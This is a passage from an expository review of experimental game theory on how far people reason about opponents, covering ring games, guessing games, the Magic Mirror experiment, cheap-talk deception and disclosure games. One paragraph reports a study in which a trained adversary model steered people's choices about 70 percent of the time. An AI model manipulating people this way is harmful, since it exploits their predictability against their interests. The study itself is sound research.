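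Alaoui and Penta report average changes, so one cannot tell from their results what share of the students had reached their bound and what share were following their beliefs. In a later version of *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026) conclude that the bound limits "a large fraction of subjects" in some treatments, and that neither explanation is sufficient alone.

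### Who adjusts to a stronger opponent

If some people can reason through more steps than they normally use and others cannot, only the first group should respond to a better opponent. Gill and Prowse (2016) ran repeated guessing games in which people faced others with similar or different scores on a cognitive test. According to Jin's (2018) summary in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, only high scorers responded to their opponents' ability.

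However, the players in these games saw the results of earlier rounds. Alaoui and Penta note that cognitive ability affected how fast Gill and Prowse's players learned but not how they first played. The difference between high and low scorers is therefore weaker evidence about how someone plays when meeting an opponent for the first time.

In some games, Georganas and colleagues told players that their opponent had scored highest or lowest on a quiz. Some players used more steps of reasoning against the stronger opponent in the undercutting games, but not in the two-person guessing games. Neither players' quiz scores nor their estimated levels predicted who would adjust. Measures of general ability may be poor predictors of whether someone has reached her limit in a particular game.

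### Ring games

To count the people who have run out of steps, researchers need a game that isolates each step of reasoning. Kneeland (2015) used ring games, in which four players each choose one of three options. Each player's payoff depends on the next player's choice, and player 4's depends on player 1's. Player 4 has a dominant strategy, so he can choose well without predicting what anyone else will do. Each person plays in all four positions.

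The games come in pairs that differ only in player 4's payoffs. In one pair that Jin used, player 4's dominant strategy is B in one game and C in the other. Player 3's own payoffs are the same in both:

| Player 3's choice | Payoff if player 4 picks B | Payoff if player 4 picks C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 26 |
| B | 8 | 36 |
| C | 24 | 28 |

If player 3 expects player 4 to act in his own interest, she picks C in the first game and B in the second. If she ignores his payoffs, she has no reason to choose differently in the two games, since her own table hasn't changed. Player 2 should change from C to A, but only if he follows player 3's reasoning about player 4. Player 1 needs one more step of reasoning and should change from B to A. A researcher can thus count how many steps a person takes into account without guessing what a level-0 player would do.

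In Kneeland's experiment, 93 percent of people were rational, meaning that they chose well when they needed no beliefs about others. Seventy-one percent also acted on the belief that others are rational. Forty-four percent also acted as if others held that belief too, and 22 percent went at least one step beyond that.

These figures again don't separate belief from ability. Someone who fails as player 1 may not have followed the chain to its end, or may doubt that player 2 has. Jin separated the two by changing the order of play. In some games, one of the middle players in the ring saw everyone else's choice before choosing. Player 1 then had to trust player 2 only to respond sensibly to a choice he could see, rather than to predict player 3's choice, but she still had to work through the same chain of payoffs. If she still failed, it could not be because she doubted his ability to predict.

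Jin had usable data from 179 people, 50 of whom played at level 2 in the ordinary games and 39 at level 3. Of the level-2 players, 21 had reached the limit of their reasoning and 21 could go further but had not expected others to do so. Of the level-3 players, 20 had reached their limit and 15 could go further. The other 12 people did not fit either description. Across both levels, limited ability accounts for 46 percent of the players and low expectations for 40 percent.

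The level-2 players at their limit also did much worse than those who could reason further on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. This supports separating the two groups at level 2, but the scores of the corresponding groups at level 3 did not differ significantly.

Jin's measure of ability covers working out payoffs and best responses, but not the extra difficulty of imagining another person's thoughts. A player might understand how Bob will respond to a choice he can see, yet struggle to imagine Bob predicting a choice he can't see. Jin would count her as someone with low expectations of Bob. The share of people who had reached a limit in their own reasoning may therefore be higher than 46 percent.

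Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2018) looked for any systematic response, rational or not, to other players' payoffs in ring games. According to Jin, 47 percent of their subjects reasoned further by this broader measure than they did when assuming that others are rational. Some people may think carefully about an opponent but expect him to follow an odd rule. Such people would not have run out of steps, but they would not be placing the opponent "one level below" themselves either.

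### Removing the other person

Another approach is to have people play against an opponent they know is fully rational. In the ring games and guessing games that Chen and colleagues ran, more participants chose the equilibrium against fully rational computers than against choices that other people had made. They also reasoned more steps ahead against the computers, so their choices against people had understated how far they could reason. Among those who faced the computers, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection and backward induction (working backward from the last move) tended to reason further, but short-term memory made no significant difference.

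Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) had each person play both sides of a two-player guessing game, choosing both numbers and collecting both payoffs, which were highest if both numbers were zero. Chen and colleagues report that 69 percent did not choose zero twice, even though they had no opponent to underestimate.

An auction experiment by Ivanov and others (2010) points to the same conclusion. People who bid too much might have expected foolish bids from their rivals, so the researchers had them bid against their own past choices. About 40 percent of people overbid, and Agranov and colleagues report that about 80 percent of these overbidders failed to respond well even to their own past bids.

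### What people say and what their choices imply

Economists can also try to measure beliefs more directly. Weizsäcker (2003), in *Ignoring the rationality of others*, estimated how error-prone people seem to think their opponents are. He started from a model in which people are more likely to choose an option the more it pays, but sometimes make mistakes. In its standard form, the probability of choosing option a is

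P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, and the sum runs over all the options b. If λ (lambda) is zero, choices are random. As λ grows, the best option becomes almost certain.

The usual version assumes that players know how error-prone the others are. Weizsäcker instead estimated one λ for a person's own choices and another for the choices she expects from her opponent. If one of two options pays 2 more than the other, a person with a λ of 1 picks it 88 percent of the time. If she thinks her opponent's λ is only 0.25, she expects him to pick the better option 62 percent of the time. A level-1 player is the extreme case, since she makes no mistakes and expects her opponent to choose at random.

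In three sets of experimental data, people on average played as if their opponents were significantly less rational than they really were. This result does not depend on sorting people into levels. But it is still inferred from people's choices, and a person who never considered her opponent's payoffs would choose in much the same way as one who considered them and decided that the opponent would ignore them.

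Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) therefore had participants in 14 two-person games choose an action and state how likely they thought each of their opponent's actions was. Agranov and colleagues report that actions and stated beliefs were inconsistent up to 40 percent of the time. According to Jin, most choices were one step below what the stated beliefs called for. For example, a person might say she expects a level-1 opponent, which calls for a level-2 choice, but make a level-1 choice.

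When asked, these people credited their opponents with some thought, but they did not use this belief when they chose. They did not underestimate their opponents by a full step, and they could conceive of the next step. A researcher who infers their beliefs from their choices will therefore underestimate how much thought they expect from others.

The evidence on stated beliefs is mixed, however. In two other studies that Jin reviews, most people responded well to the beliefs they reported, and in a third, 66 percent of choices matched those beliefs. Researchers also disagree about whether asking people for their beliefs changes how they play. If it does, someone who predicts a thoughtful opponent may have started thinking about that opponent only when the experimenter asked.

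A gradual loss of precision may explain part of the gap between belief and action. In *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) studied a game in which participants could learn from others' decisions and pay for private information, and found that they bought too much of it. When the researchers allowed a different error rate for each level of reasoning, they found that participants' inferences became noisier at higher levels and that participants used only short chains of reasoning. A person whose reasoning gets noisier with each step has no sharp limit on the number of steps she can take, but she may sensibly put little weight on the third or fourth.

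### When a low estimate is correct

Even a person who really does expect little of the others may be right, because most people stop early. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, the average first guess was 36.7. Ignoring the small effect of a player's own number, each guess implies an expectation that we can compare with this result:

| Guess | Average the player expects | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 (level 1) | 50 | 13.3 too high |
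| 22.2 (level 2) | 33.3 | 3.4 too low |
| 14.8 (level 3) | 22.2 | 14.5 too low |
| 0 (equilibrium) | 0 | 36.7 too low |

A player whose expectation is too high underestimates the others, and only the level-1 player does so here. The level-2 player is nearly right about the average, though she wrongly thinks that everyone reasons alike. The level-3 player believes that everyone else is one step behind her, but she still overestimates them because the typical player is further behind. Ohtsubo and Rapoport (2006), whom Chen and colleagues quote, similarly say that people who work out the equilibrium "perhaps should not assume" that the others are as smart as they are.

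In ring games, whether such doubts are reasonable depends on the player's position. Kneeland found that 93 percent of players were rational, so it would be a mistake to expect player 4 to overlook his dominant strategy. But player 1 has to rely on player 2 completing a chain of reasoning that only 44 percent of people completed. She has good reason to doubt that player 2 will do so, though whether she should change her own choice depends on the payoffs.

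Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied experts in games where players take turns. When the experts learned that their opponent was inexperienced, or inferred it from his earlier play, they exploited his weakness at backward induction. Such a low estimate is a judgment about a particular opponent, and it becomes a mistake only if the player keeps it against a better one.

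The claim that people think others are a step or two behind therefore describes their choices better than their beliefs. It fits the beliefs of the 40 percent of Jin's level-2 and level-3 players who could have gone further, and probably those of many people who know nothing about their opponent, but not those of people who cannot respond well even to a random computer or to themselves. Level-1 players are the least certain case. They are common in most experiments, and their guesses, taken at face value, imply the clearest underestimation. Jin distinguished limited ability from low expectations only at levels 2 and 3, so Jin's results don't show how many level-1 players have a low opinion of others and how many stopped after one step.

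## What do people do when they think the other player is smarter?

A player who has reached the limit of her reasoning may still suspect that her opponent can reason further. She can do little with this suspicion, because predicting and responding to an opponent who takes m steps of reasoning requires her to follow those m steps and then take one more. She therefore cannot do this for an opponent who reasons as far as her own limit or beyond it.

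Suppose a player in the two-thirds guessing game can take at most two steps of reasoning. She sees that people who expect random guesses will write 33.3, so she writes 22.2. If she then learns that her opponents also take two steps, she would have to work out that they will write 22.2 and respond with 14.8, but that requires a third step, which she cannot take.

In the guessing game, if she has noticed that more reasoning leads to lower numbers, she can go a little lower against clever opponents without knowing what they will write. But in a game of pursuit, the best direction keeps changing as the reasoning gets deeper, so Ash learns nothing about where his pursuers will ride from hearing that they are clever.

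Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models leave out the player who thinks her opponent is smarter, since everyone in them is certain that the others are at lower levels. Alaoui and Penta's model includes her but has her play at the limit of her own reasoning. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, asked what else she might believe. If she is rational and thinks her opponent may be cleverer, she can reasonably assume that he is rational too, so his choice is a best response to some belief, though she doesn't know which one.

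How much a player gains by assuming her opponent is rational depends on the game. If he has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for him whatever she does, she can predict his move from his rationality alone. If each of his options is a best response to something she might do, knowing that he is rational doesn't let her rule any of them out.

When players meet repeatedly, a player can also notice that her predictions are failing. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes artificial agents with an added mechanism that detects anomalies in an opponent's behavior. These agents can detect that a more sophisticated opponent is deceiving them even when they can't work out how the deception works. In a single encounter, a player has no earlier behavior to check, so she has to rely on her prior beliefs about her opponent.

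### Two games for Ann and Bob

Halevy and colleagues designed two games to identify people who think their opponent is rational but can't predict him. Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column without seeing each other's choice. Each cell shows Ann's payoff in Canadian dollars, followed by Bob's. This is the large game:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
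| **b** | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| **c** | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| **d** | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

Suppose first that Ann can reason as level-k models describe, starting from a level-0 player who chooses at random. A level-1 Bob picks C because it pays him 9.50 on average against a random row, more than any other column. A level-1 Ann picks a, so a level-2 Bob picks B. A level-3 Ann responds with b, so a level-4 Bob picks C again. At every level above 0, Bob picks B or C, never A or D.

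This guarantees Ann a good result. If she thinks Bob will pick B with probability p and C otherwise, row a pays her 13 − p dollars on average and row b pays 14p. The better row always pays at least $12.13 on average, with the minimum at p = 13/15, where the two rows are equal. If Ann can model Bob and considers him rational, she should therefore value the large game at more than $12, even if she dislikes risk, since row a never pays less than $12 against B or C.

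If Ann believes only that Bob is rational, she can't rule out any of his columns, because each is a best response to one of her rows: A to c, B to a, C to b and D to d. If she considers all four equally likely, her best row is a, which pays only $9 on average.

In the other game, which we can call the dominance game, she doesn't need to know how Bob reasons:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
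| **b** | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **c** | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

Column A pays Bob more than B or C in every row. If he is rational, he picks A, and Ann gets $12 by picking c. If Ann can model Bob, she should therefore prefer the large game. If she values the dominance game at least as highly, her beliefs about Bob differ from those level-k reasoning would give her.

Doubts about Bob's rationality don't change this. Even if Ann thinks there is an even chance that he picks at random, row a of the large game still pays her at least 10.50 on average, while the best row of the dominance game pays 9.33. Halevy and colleagues therefore regard their count of people who cannot model their opponent as conservative. The count also misses some people who have no real model of Bob, because they happen to be optimistic about what he will do in the large game.

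### Putting a price on each game

The experiment took place online in April 2020. All 235 participants, students at the University of Toronto, were in Ann's position. Each played against two possible opponents, an undergraduate from any discipline and a PhD student in economics. Participants learned from the instructions that the PhD student had taken several advanced courses highly relevant to the experiment. The opponents had made their choices in earlier sessions against members of their own group, so the PhD student had been trying to outthink another PhD student.

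The participants first chose a row in each game against each opponent. They had to spend at least three minutes on each decision and could write notes about their reasons. Later they saw these notes again and made a series of choices between playing the game with the row they had picked and taking a sure amount of money. The sure amounts rose from $8 to $14 in 25-cent steps, and the point at which a participant switched to the money showed how much she valued the game. One of these choices, drawn at random, determined her payment.

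In the supplement to the revised *Magic Mirror on the Wall*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) report that, across all 235 participants, people valued the dominance game at least as highly as the large game in 258 of 470 comparisons (54.9 percent). Level-k models, cognitive hierarchy models and Nash equilibrium all predict that nobody would do this. In Nash equilibrium, the large game is worth 12.13 to Ann and the dominance game is worth 12.

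Some of these participants had probably misunderstood something. In the dominance game, a quarter of the choices were for rows a or b, which are poor responses to a rational Bob. When the 2021 analysis excluded people who chose row b in that game or whose valuations made no sense given the row they had picked, the share hardly changed, at 170 of 322 comparisons (52.8 percent).

The prices reflect some real preference, along with a good deal of noise. People who named prices at random would also produce a share close to one half. But about 67 percent of participants ranked the two games the same way against both opponents, compared with the 50 percent we would expect from random prices.

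The participants' notes also suggest a real difference. Halevy and colleagues read the notes of people who seemed confident that their opponent was rational. Among those who valued the dominance game at least as highly as the large game, 67 percent of the notes on the dominance game indicated that the opponent's action was predictable, compared with 34 percent of the notes on the large game. Among those who preferred the large game, the figures were 41 percent for the dominance game and 46 percent for the large game. Not everyone wrote notes, and each percentage is based on 39 to 86 notes.

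Halevy and colleagues also found that the pattern was stronger among people who were confident in their opponent's rationality, appearing in 113 of 177 comparisons (64 percent). This figure is less informative than it looks because they identified confident people by their price of $12 or $12.25 for the dominance game, and selecting people who priced one game highly makes that game more likely to have the higher price in a comparison.

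### Experts were no harder to predict

If people think of a better-trained opponent as someone who reasons beyond their reach, they should find the PhD student harder to predict in the large game. They should also be more confident that he will find his dominant strategy in the dominance game. Both considerations favor the dominance game when the opponent is an expert, and Halevy and colleagues expected this result. The full sample shows the opposite tendency:

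| Valued the dominance game at least as highly | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Against both opponents | 90 | 38.3% |
| Against neither opponent | 67 | 28.5% |
| Only against the PhD student | 29 | 12.3% |
| Only against the undergraduate | 49 | 20.9% |

One person in eight (29 people) behaved as if they could model an undergraduate but not an economics PhD student, while one in five (49 people) did the reverse. If the label made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. Overall, 59 percent valued the dominance game at least as highly as the large game against the undergraduate, and 51 percent did so against the PhD student. The PhD label also raised the value of the large game relative to the dominance game by 36 cents on average, with a standard error of 17 cents.

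Perhaps people think they know roughly what method an economist follows, whereas an undergraduate might do anything. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It would fit with the findings of Agranov and colleagues, whose students guessed lower against graduate students and so apparently had some idea of how training affects people's choices. But in a guessing game, players only need to know that experts guess lower. In the large game, an expert might stop at B or at C, and if Ann thinks she can predict which, she may be mistaken.

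These results complicate Camerer and colleagues' suggestion that players overlook deeper thinkers because they don't always recognize their own limits. The 90 people who valued the dominance game at least as highly against both opponents did not behave as if they were sure they were one step ahead. Many seem to have recognized that they couldn't tell what the other person would do, and were willing to give up some expected money to avoid depending on that person's choice. But their difficulty doesn't seem to come from thinking the opponent was smarter, since most of them had the same difficulty with a fellow undergraduate.

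About 30 percent of participants would have been in this group if their rankings against the two opponents had been unrelated, so some of the 38 percent got there by chance. Halevy and colleagues are also more cautious in their January 2025 abstract than in the 2021 original, where they wrote that the behavior "reflects" a player's belief that she cannot model others. They now write that it "could reveal" a belief outside the level-k family of models, and such beliefs would include the belief that an opponent reasons further than she does.

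### Simplicity, unknown odds and rounding

People might prefer the dominance game because it is smaller. To check this, Halevy and colleagues added two control games with three rows and three columns. Both give Ann the same payoffs as the dominance game but change Bob's so that he no longer has a dominant strategy. In one control game, the only equilibrium requires both players to randomize. The other has an equilibrium in which Ann picks c, Bob picks A and Ann gets $12, as in the dominance game. But here Ann can't be sure that Bob will pick A just because he is rational.

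Someone who likes small games should value all three about equally. When Halevy and colleagues removed everyone who valued them this way, 134 of the remaining 263 comparisons (51.0 percent) still contradicted the level-k prediction. When they removed those who seemed drawn to equilibria without randomizing, 171 of the remaining 334 (51.2 percent) contradicted it. Participants also valued the dominance game at $12 or $12.25 much more often than either control game, which suggests that they noticed Bob's dominant strategy and trusted him to use it.

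The controls don't rule out the possibility that participants prefer games that are easy to think through. In the dominance game, the reasoning ends after two steps, while in the large game it goes around in a circle. One participant wrote, "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum". Such a person may be able to follow Bob's reasoning for several steps and find that it never settles on an answer. She can't predict him, but that doesn't mean she thinks he is smarter than she is, and she might have the same trouble predicting herself.

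Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds, could produce the same ranking. Suppose Ann is sure that Bob will pick B or C but has no idea how likely each is, and she judges every row by its worst result. Row a guarantees her 12 and no other row guarantees more, so she values the large game at $12, the same as the dominance game. The researchers would wrongly conclude that she can't model Bob. They calculated that such a person would value one control game at $8 and the other at $11, and found only two choices that fit.

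That result counts against ambiguity aversion as an alternative explanation to the inability to predict, but a person can have both. If Ann can't narrow Bob's options down to B and C, she faces unknown odds over all four columns, and if she dislikes unknown odds, the large game is even less attractive to her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people switch levels because they dislike uncertainty about the odds they face, which could also be true of people who can't predict the other player.

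The price list's 25-cent steps cause a smaller problem. If Ann can model Bob, she might value the large game at $12.13 and the dominance game at $12, and the list could record both as $12.25. Ties like this occurred in 24 of the 322 comparisons in the 2021 analysis, and all 24 were counted against level-k reasoning. If they were not counted as contradictions, the share of comparisons that contradict the prediction would fall from 53 percent to 45.

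### The role of the starting point

The argument that Bob never picks A or D depends on level-0 players choosing at random. Suppose Ann thinks instead that a naive player in her position would pick c. Bob's best response to c is A, Ann's best response to A is d, Bob's best response to d is D, and Ann's best response to D is c, which completes a second circle. If Ann reasons this way but doesn't know where Bob will stop, she might expect as little as 10.40 from the large game, which is what she would expect if she thought Bob had an 80 percent chance of picking A and a 20 percent chance of picking D. She would then prefer the dominance game even though she reasons exactly as level-k models describe.

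This probably explains only a minority of the results. Someone who expects A or D should pick c or d, and participants did so in only 109 of 470 cases in the large game. Even if participants valued the dominance game at least as highly as the large game in all 109 cases, this would explain fewer than half of the 258 comparisons that contradict the prediction. In at least 149 of those comparisons, participants picked a or b, the rows that level-k reasoning from a random starting point recommends, but did not value the large game as that reasoning implies.

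*Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) compares level-k analysis with epistemic game theory, which studies what players believe about one another's beliefs. Level-k analysis makes a fixed assumption about what players initially expect, while epistemic game theory allows any initial expectation. A player who thinks only that her opponent is rational fits easily into the second approach.

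Liu and Ziegler combine the two approaches and show that level-k models predict little without a fixed starting point. They let the starting point vary and keep only the idea common to all level-k models, that players believe their opponents are at lower levels. They prove that the possible choices at any level, however high, are then exactly the "justifiable" ones, meaning those that are a best response to at least one belief about the opponent. In the large game, all four rows and all four columns are justifiable, so no choice of row could contradict level-k reasoning in this broad sense. Liu and Ziegler call the theorem essentially an impossibility result for experimenters.

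### A level is not a limit

Liu and Ziegler use k for a player's level, which reflects her beliefs about her opponents, and n for the number of reasoning steps she actually carries out. They prove that a player makes the choice the classic model predicts for level k only if n is at least k. If n is smaller, the theory implies only that her choice survives n rounds of the kind of elimination described for the guessing game, and the cognitive hierarchy version implies even less.

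In the large game, every row is a best response to some column, and every column to some row, so elimination removes nothing. Suppose Ann believes that Bob is at level 2, which makes her a level-3 player, but she can carry out only two steps of reasoning. The classic model predicts that she will pick b. In Liu and Ziegler's framework, she might pick any of the four rows, because she can't finish the calculation that singles out b. Believing that an opponent is at a particular level doesn't help a player who can't work out what that level implies.

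Separating k from n is not enough to model the Magic Mirror experiment. Liu and Ziegler assume that all players can reason without limit, though they note that if n has a maximum, their results still hold for levels up to that maximum. Their players also still believe that everyone else is at a lower level, so the framework cannot represent a player who suspects that her opponent is at a higher level than she is.

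The framework affects how researchers should interpret the levels they estimate. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) observe in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* that economists typically attribute limited reasoning about others' rationality to limited ability. Liu and Ziegler argue that experimenters can instead treat an estimated level as the player's belief about how far opponents reason.

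The large game suggests that, for some people, neither interpretation is right. Participants picked row a in 298 of 470 cases, so a researcher who saw only these choices would classify most of them as level 1 or level 2. But row a is also the best choice for someone who has no idea what Bob will do and so considers all four columns equally likely. Only the value she puts on the game, about $9, distinguishes her from a level-2 player, who is certain that Bob will pick C and values the game at $13.

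## What does the deeper reasoner gain?

A player who can reason further than her opponent earns more only if she stops at the right step. In the 11–20 game, players receive the amount they request, plus a bonus of 20 if they request exactly one less than the other player. Against an opponent who requests 19, a player who requests 18 earns 38, while the opponent earns 19. If she reasons one step further and requests 17, she earns only 17, which is less than her opponent earns and less than the 20 she could have earned by requesting 20 without reasoning about him.

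Real opponents don't all ask for the same amount. Suppose 20 percent of them ask for 20, 40 percent for 19, 30 percent for 18 and 10 percent for 17:

| Request | Steps of reasoning | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 19 | 1 | 19 + 0.2 × 20 = 23 |
| 18 | 2 | 18 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 |
| 17 | 3 | 17 + 0.3 × 20 = 23 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 + 0.1 × 20 = 18 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 |

The first two steps of reasoning raise a player's payoff by 6, the third lowers it by 3, and a fourth leaves her with less than if she had taken none. Randomizing with the equilibrium probabilities earns an average of 20.05 against these opponents, almost the same as always asking for 20.

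In the two-thirds guessing game, equilibrium reasoning does even worse. Against a large cognitive hierarchy population with a mean of 1.5 steps, the target is about 22.3, so the equilibrium player, who guesses zero, misses by that much. Everyone above level 0 guesses between 22.3 and 33.3 and so comes closer, as does anyone at level 0 whose random guess is below 44.6. About 88 percent of the population therefore beats the equilibrium player. A classic level-4 player, who guesses 9.9, misses by 12.4, slightly more than a level-1 player, who misses by 11.

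### Knowing the opponent or thinking further

These losses come from misjudging the opponents, not from the ability to reason further than they do. A player who can take ten steps and knows that the others take one will take two. Her ability to take more does no harm, but it helps only if the others improve. If she can already think one step beyond them, she gains more from a better estimate of where they stop than from an eleventh step.

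The deeper reasoner only has to be right about whatever determines her payoff. A classic level-2 player in the guessing game is wrong about most individuals, but her guess is almost on target because she is nearly right about the average.

A player can also get a good model of her opponents from data, without following their reasoning. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They trained a neural network to imitate how people learn from rewards, then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices. New participants then repeatedly chose between two options, and before each choice the adversary set which options would give a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, but participants still chose the option it was steering them toward about 70 percent of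 the time. The adversary tended to assign the other option's rewards to turns when participants were unlikely to choose that option, so they missed many of those rewards.

The adversary needed only a good prediction of the participant's next choice and did not work through any chain of "I think that you think". Participants were trying to learn which option was rewarded, not to outguess an opponent, so the experiment shows how predictable people can be but not how deeply they reason. In a game of investment and repayment, the researchers trained one adversary to maximize its own earnings and another to equalize both sides' earnings, so the same kind of model can be used to exploit people or to treat them fairly.

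### Lying to people who believe

A player who knows that others take messages at face value can profit by lying to them. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, took as his example the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies could land at Calais, which was closer to England, or in Normandy, and the Germans had to decide which to defend. The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* give simplified payoffs, with the Allies' payoff first:

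| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

In equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais 40 percent of the time, the Germans defend it 60 percent of the time, and the Allies earn 0.2 on average. Before the landing, the Allies can send a message about where they will attack. Economists call such a message cheap talk because sending it doesn't directly change the payoffs or commit the sender to anything.

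In equilibrium, the Germans ignore the message. As Crawford (2019) explains in *Deceived while Rational?*, if they could learn anything from it, they would use that information to improve their own result. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the Allies would then do better to send an uninformative message. Yet the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans put too much of their defense at Calais.

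Crawford's 2003 model accounts for this by allowing some players to be less than fully rational, and others to know it and respond. If the Germans believe what they hear, the Allies earn 1 by feinting at Calais and landing in Normandy. They would earn 2 by feinting at Normandy and landing at Calais, so it seems odd that they chose the smaller payoff.

The smaller prize can be safer. Suppose a share b of German commanders believe the message, and the rest defend Calais whatever they hear because it is the more valuable target. A feint at Calais then earns 1 for certain, since both groups defend Calais. A feint at Normandy earns 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1 on average, which is more than 1 only if b is above two thirds. The Allies should therefore feint at Calais unless they are confident that more than two thirds of the commanders would believe the message.

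Rational commanders would be less predictable. Crawford finds that rational players sometimes exploit the others without being fooled themselves, and sometimes behave in a way that protects everyone. With the payoffs above, if 30 percent of commanders believe every message, the other 70 percent can protect them by defending Calais 43 percent of the time after hearing "Calais" and 86 percent of the time after hearing "Normandy". Germans as a whole then defend Calais 60 percent of the time after either message, as in equilibrium, so the Allies gain nothing by lying. If believers make up more than 40 percent, the rest cannot compensate for them after a "Normandy" message.

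Someone who sees through simple lies can fall for a more complicated one. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, which Crawford also discusses, the defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the terrible Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming lights campfires along the Huarong Road and waits there in ambush. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses the Huarong Road and is caught, whereas a more trusting general would have taken the main road and escaped.

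Ignoring every message is a poor defense when the two sides share some interests. A stock analyst and an investor both want the investor to avoid bad stocks, but an analyst whose bank hopes to do business with a company also wants investors to keep that company's shares. According to Crawford, equilibrium theory predicts that the analyst will be deliberately vague, and that the closer the two sides' interests are, the more the investor can learn. The theory does not explain why people in the investor's position tend to be too trusting, or why those in the analyst's position tend to exaggerate in the direction that exploits this.

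Crawford illustrates the problem with a case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought against Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch. Blodget publicly kept a favorable rating on an internet marketing company while its shares fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, but privately disparaged the stock to colleagues. Investors who knew how strongly analysts' incentives favored good ratings could have discounted this one, while those who took it at face value had no reason to sell.

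### What silence reveals

People who cannot lie may still be able to hide bad news by saying nothing, though in theory this shouldn't work. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) quotes the economist George Akerlof on car insurers that offer to track how people drive. Careful drivers accept in the hope of a lower premium. Insurers can then tell that the remaining drivers are riskier on average, and raise their premiums. This gives the most careful of the remaining drivers a reason to accept too, and the process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst drivers refuse.

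If everyone foresees the whole process, all but the worst drivers accept at once. Benndorf and colleagues tested how far people foresee it in a game with six workers of different productivity. A worker who discloses her productivity receives it as her wage, minus a fee. Workers who stay silent all receive the average productivity of the silent group. With a fee of 100, a worker's decision depends on what she expects of those above her:

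| Productivity | Wage if she discloses | Wage if she is silent and all workers above her disclose | Steps needed to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | 507 | 483 | 1 |
| 582 | 482 | 458 | 2 |
| 551 | 451 | 427 | 3 |
| 510 | 410 | 386 | 4 |
| 448 | 348 | 324 | 5 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | never discloses |

The number of steps is counted on the assumption that level-0 workers stay silent. The worker with a productivity of 582 would earn 483 if everyone stayed silent, slightly more than the 482 she gets by disclosing, so she should disclose only if she expects the most productive worker to do so. The worker with a productivity of 448 has to foresee the decisions of four others. With a fee of 28, the top three workers gain by disclosing even if nobody else does, and the next two need only two steps.

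The researchers varied the fee and, in some groups, let players see one another's current choices and revise their own for five minutes, so that nobody had to predict anything. They measured how many of the top five workers disclosed:

| | Others' choices hidden | Others' choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Fee of 100** | 55% | 67% |
| **Fee of 28** | 78% | 95% |

When the fee was high and choices were hidden, none of the 11 workers with a productivity of 448 disclosed. Limited depth of reasoning predicts this pattern, but some of the evidence is weaker. The difference between hidden and visible choices was not statistically significant with the high fee, and more than a quarter of the most productive workers stayed silent in the hardest version, although disclosing required only one step of reasoning from them.

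In this game, a formula set the wages and always paid silent workers what they were worth on average. Human employers might be more generous. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested human receivers in an experiment where a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, and the sender earned more from higher guesses. Li and Schipper (2020) report in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* that senders disclosed 95 percent of 4s and 5s and more than 80 percent of 3s, but only 43 percent of 2s.

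If senders never disclosed a 1, the numbers they hid averaged at most about 1.7 at these rates. A receiver who worked this out would guess low whenever a sender stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 would do better to disclose it. But receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, so senders gained by hiding low numbers. Benndorf and colleagues report that feedback on earlier rounds brought play closer to equilibrium. They also cite evidence from outside the laboratory. Business schools publicize the rankings in which they did well, and before the United States made nutrition labels mandatory, low-fat foods had them while fattier ones often did not.

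Li and Schipper's own experiment suggests that people can be much better at this. They had 372 students at the University of California, Davis, play 30 rounds as sellers and buyers, changing roles and partners. The seller knew her product's quality, which was 1, 2, 3 or 4. She couldn't lie but could be vague, for example by telling the buyer it was "2, 3 or 4". The buyer then bought between one and four units at $4 each, and earned the most by matching the number of units to the quality.

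A fully reasoning buyer assumes the lowest quality that the seller's message allows, because a seller with anything better would have ruled that quality out. In sessions where all 30 rounds had four quality levels, 75.7 percent of encounters ended as this argument predicts, compared with the 11.7 percent expected if both sides had chosen at random. Even in the first round, half of the sellers and 57 percent of the buyers made choices consistent with the highest level of reasoning the game could detect, which was the sixth for sellers and the seventh for buyers.

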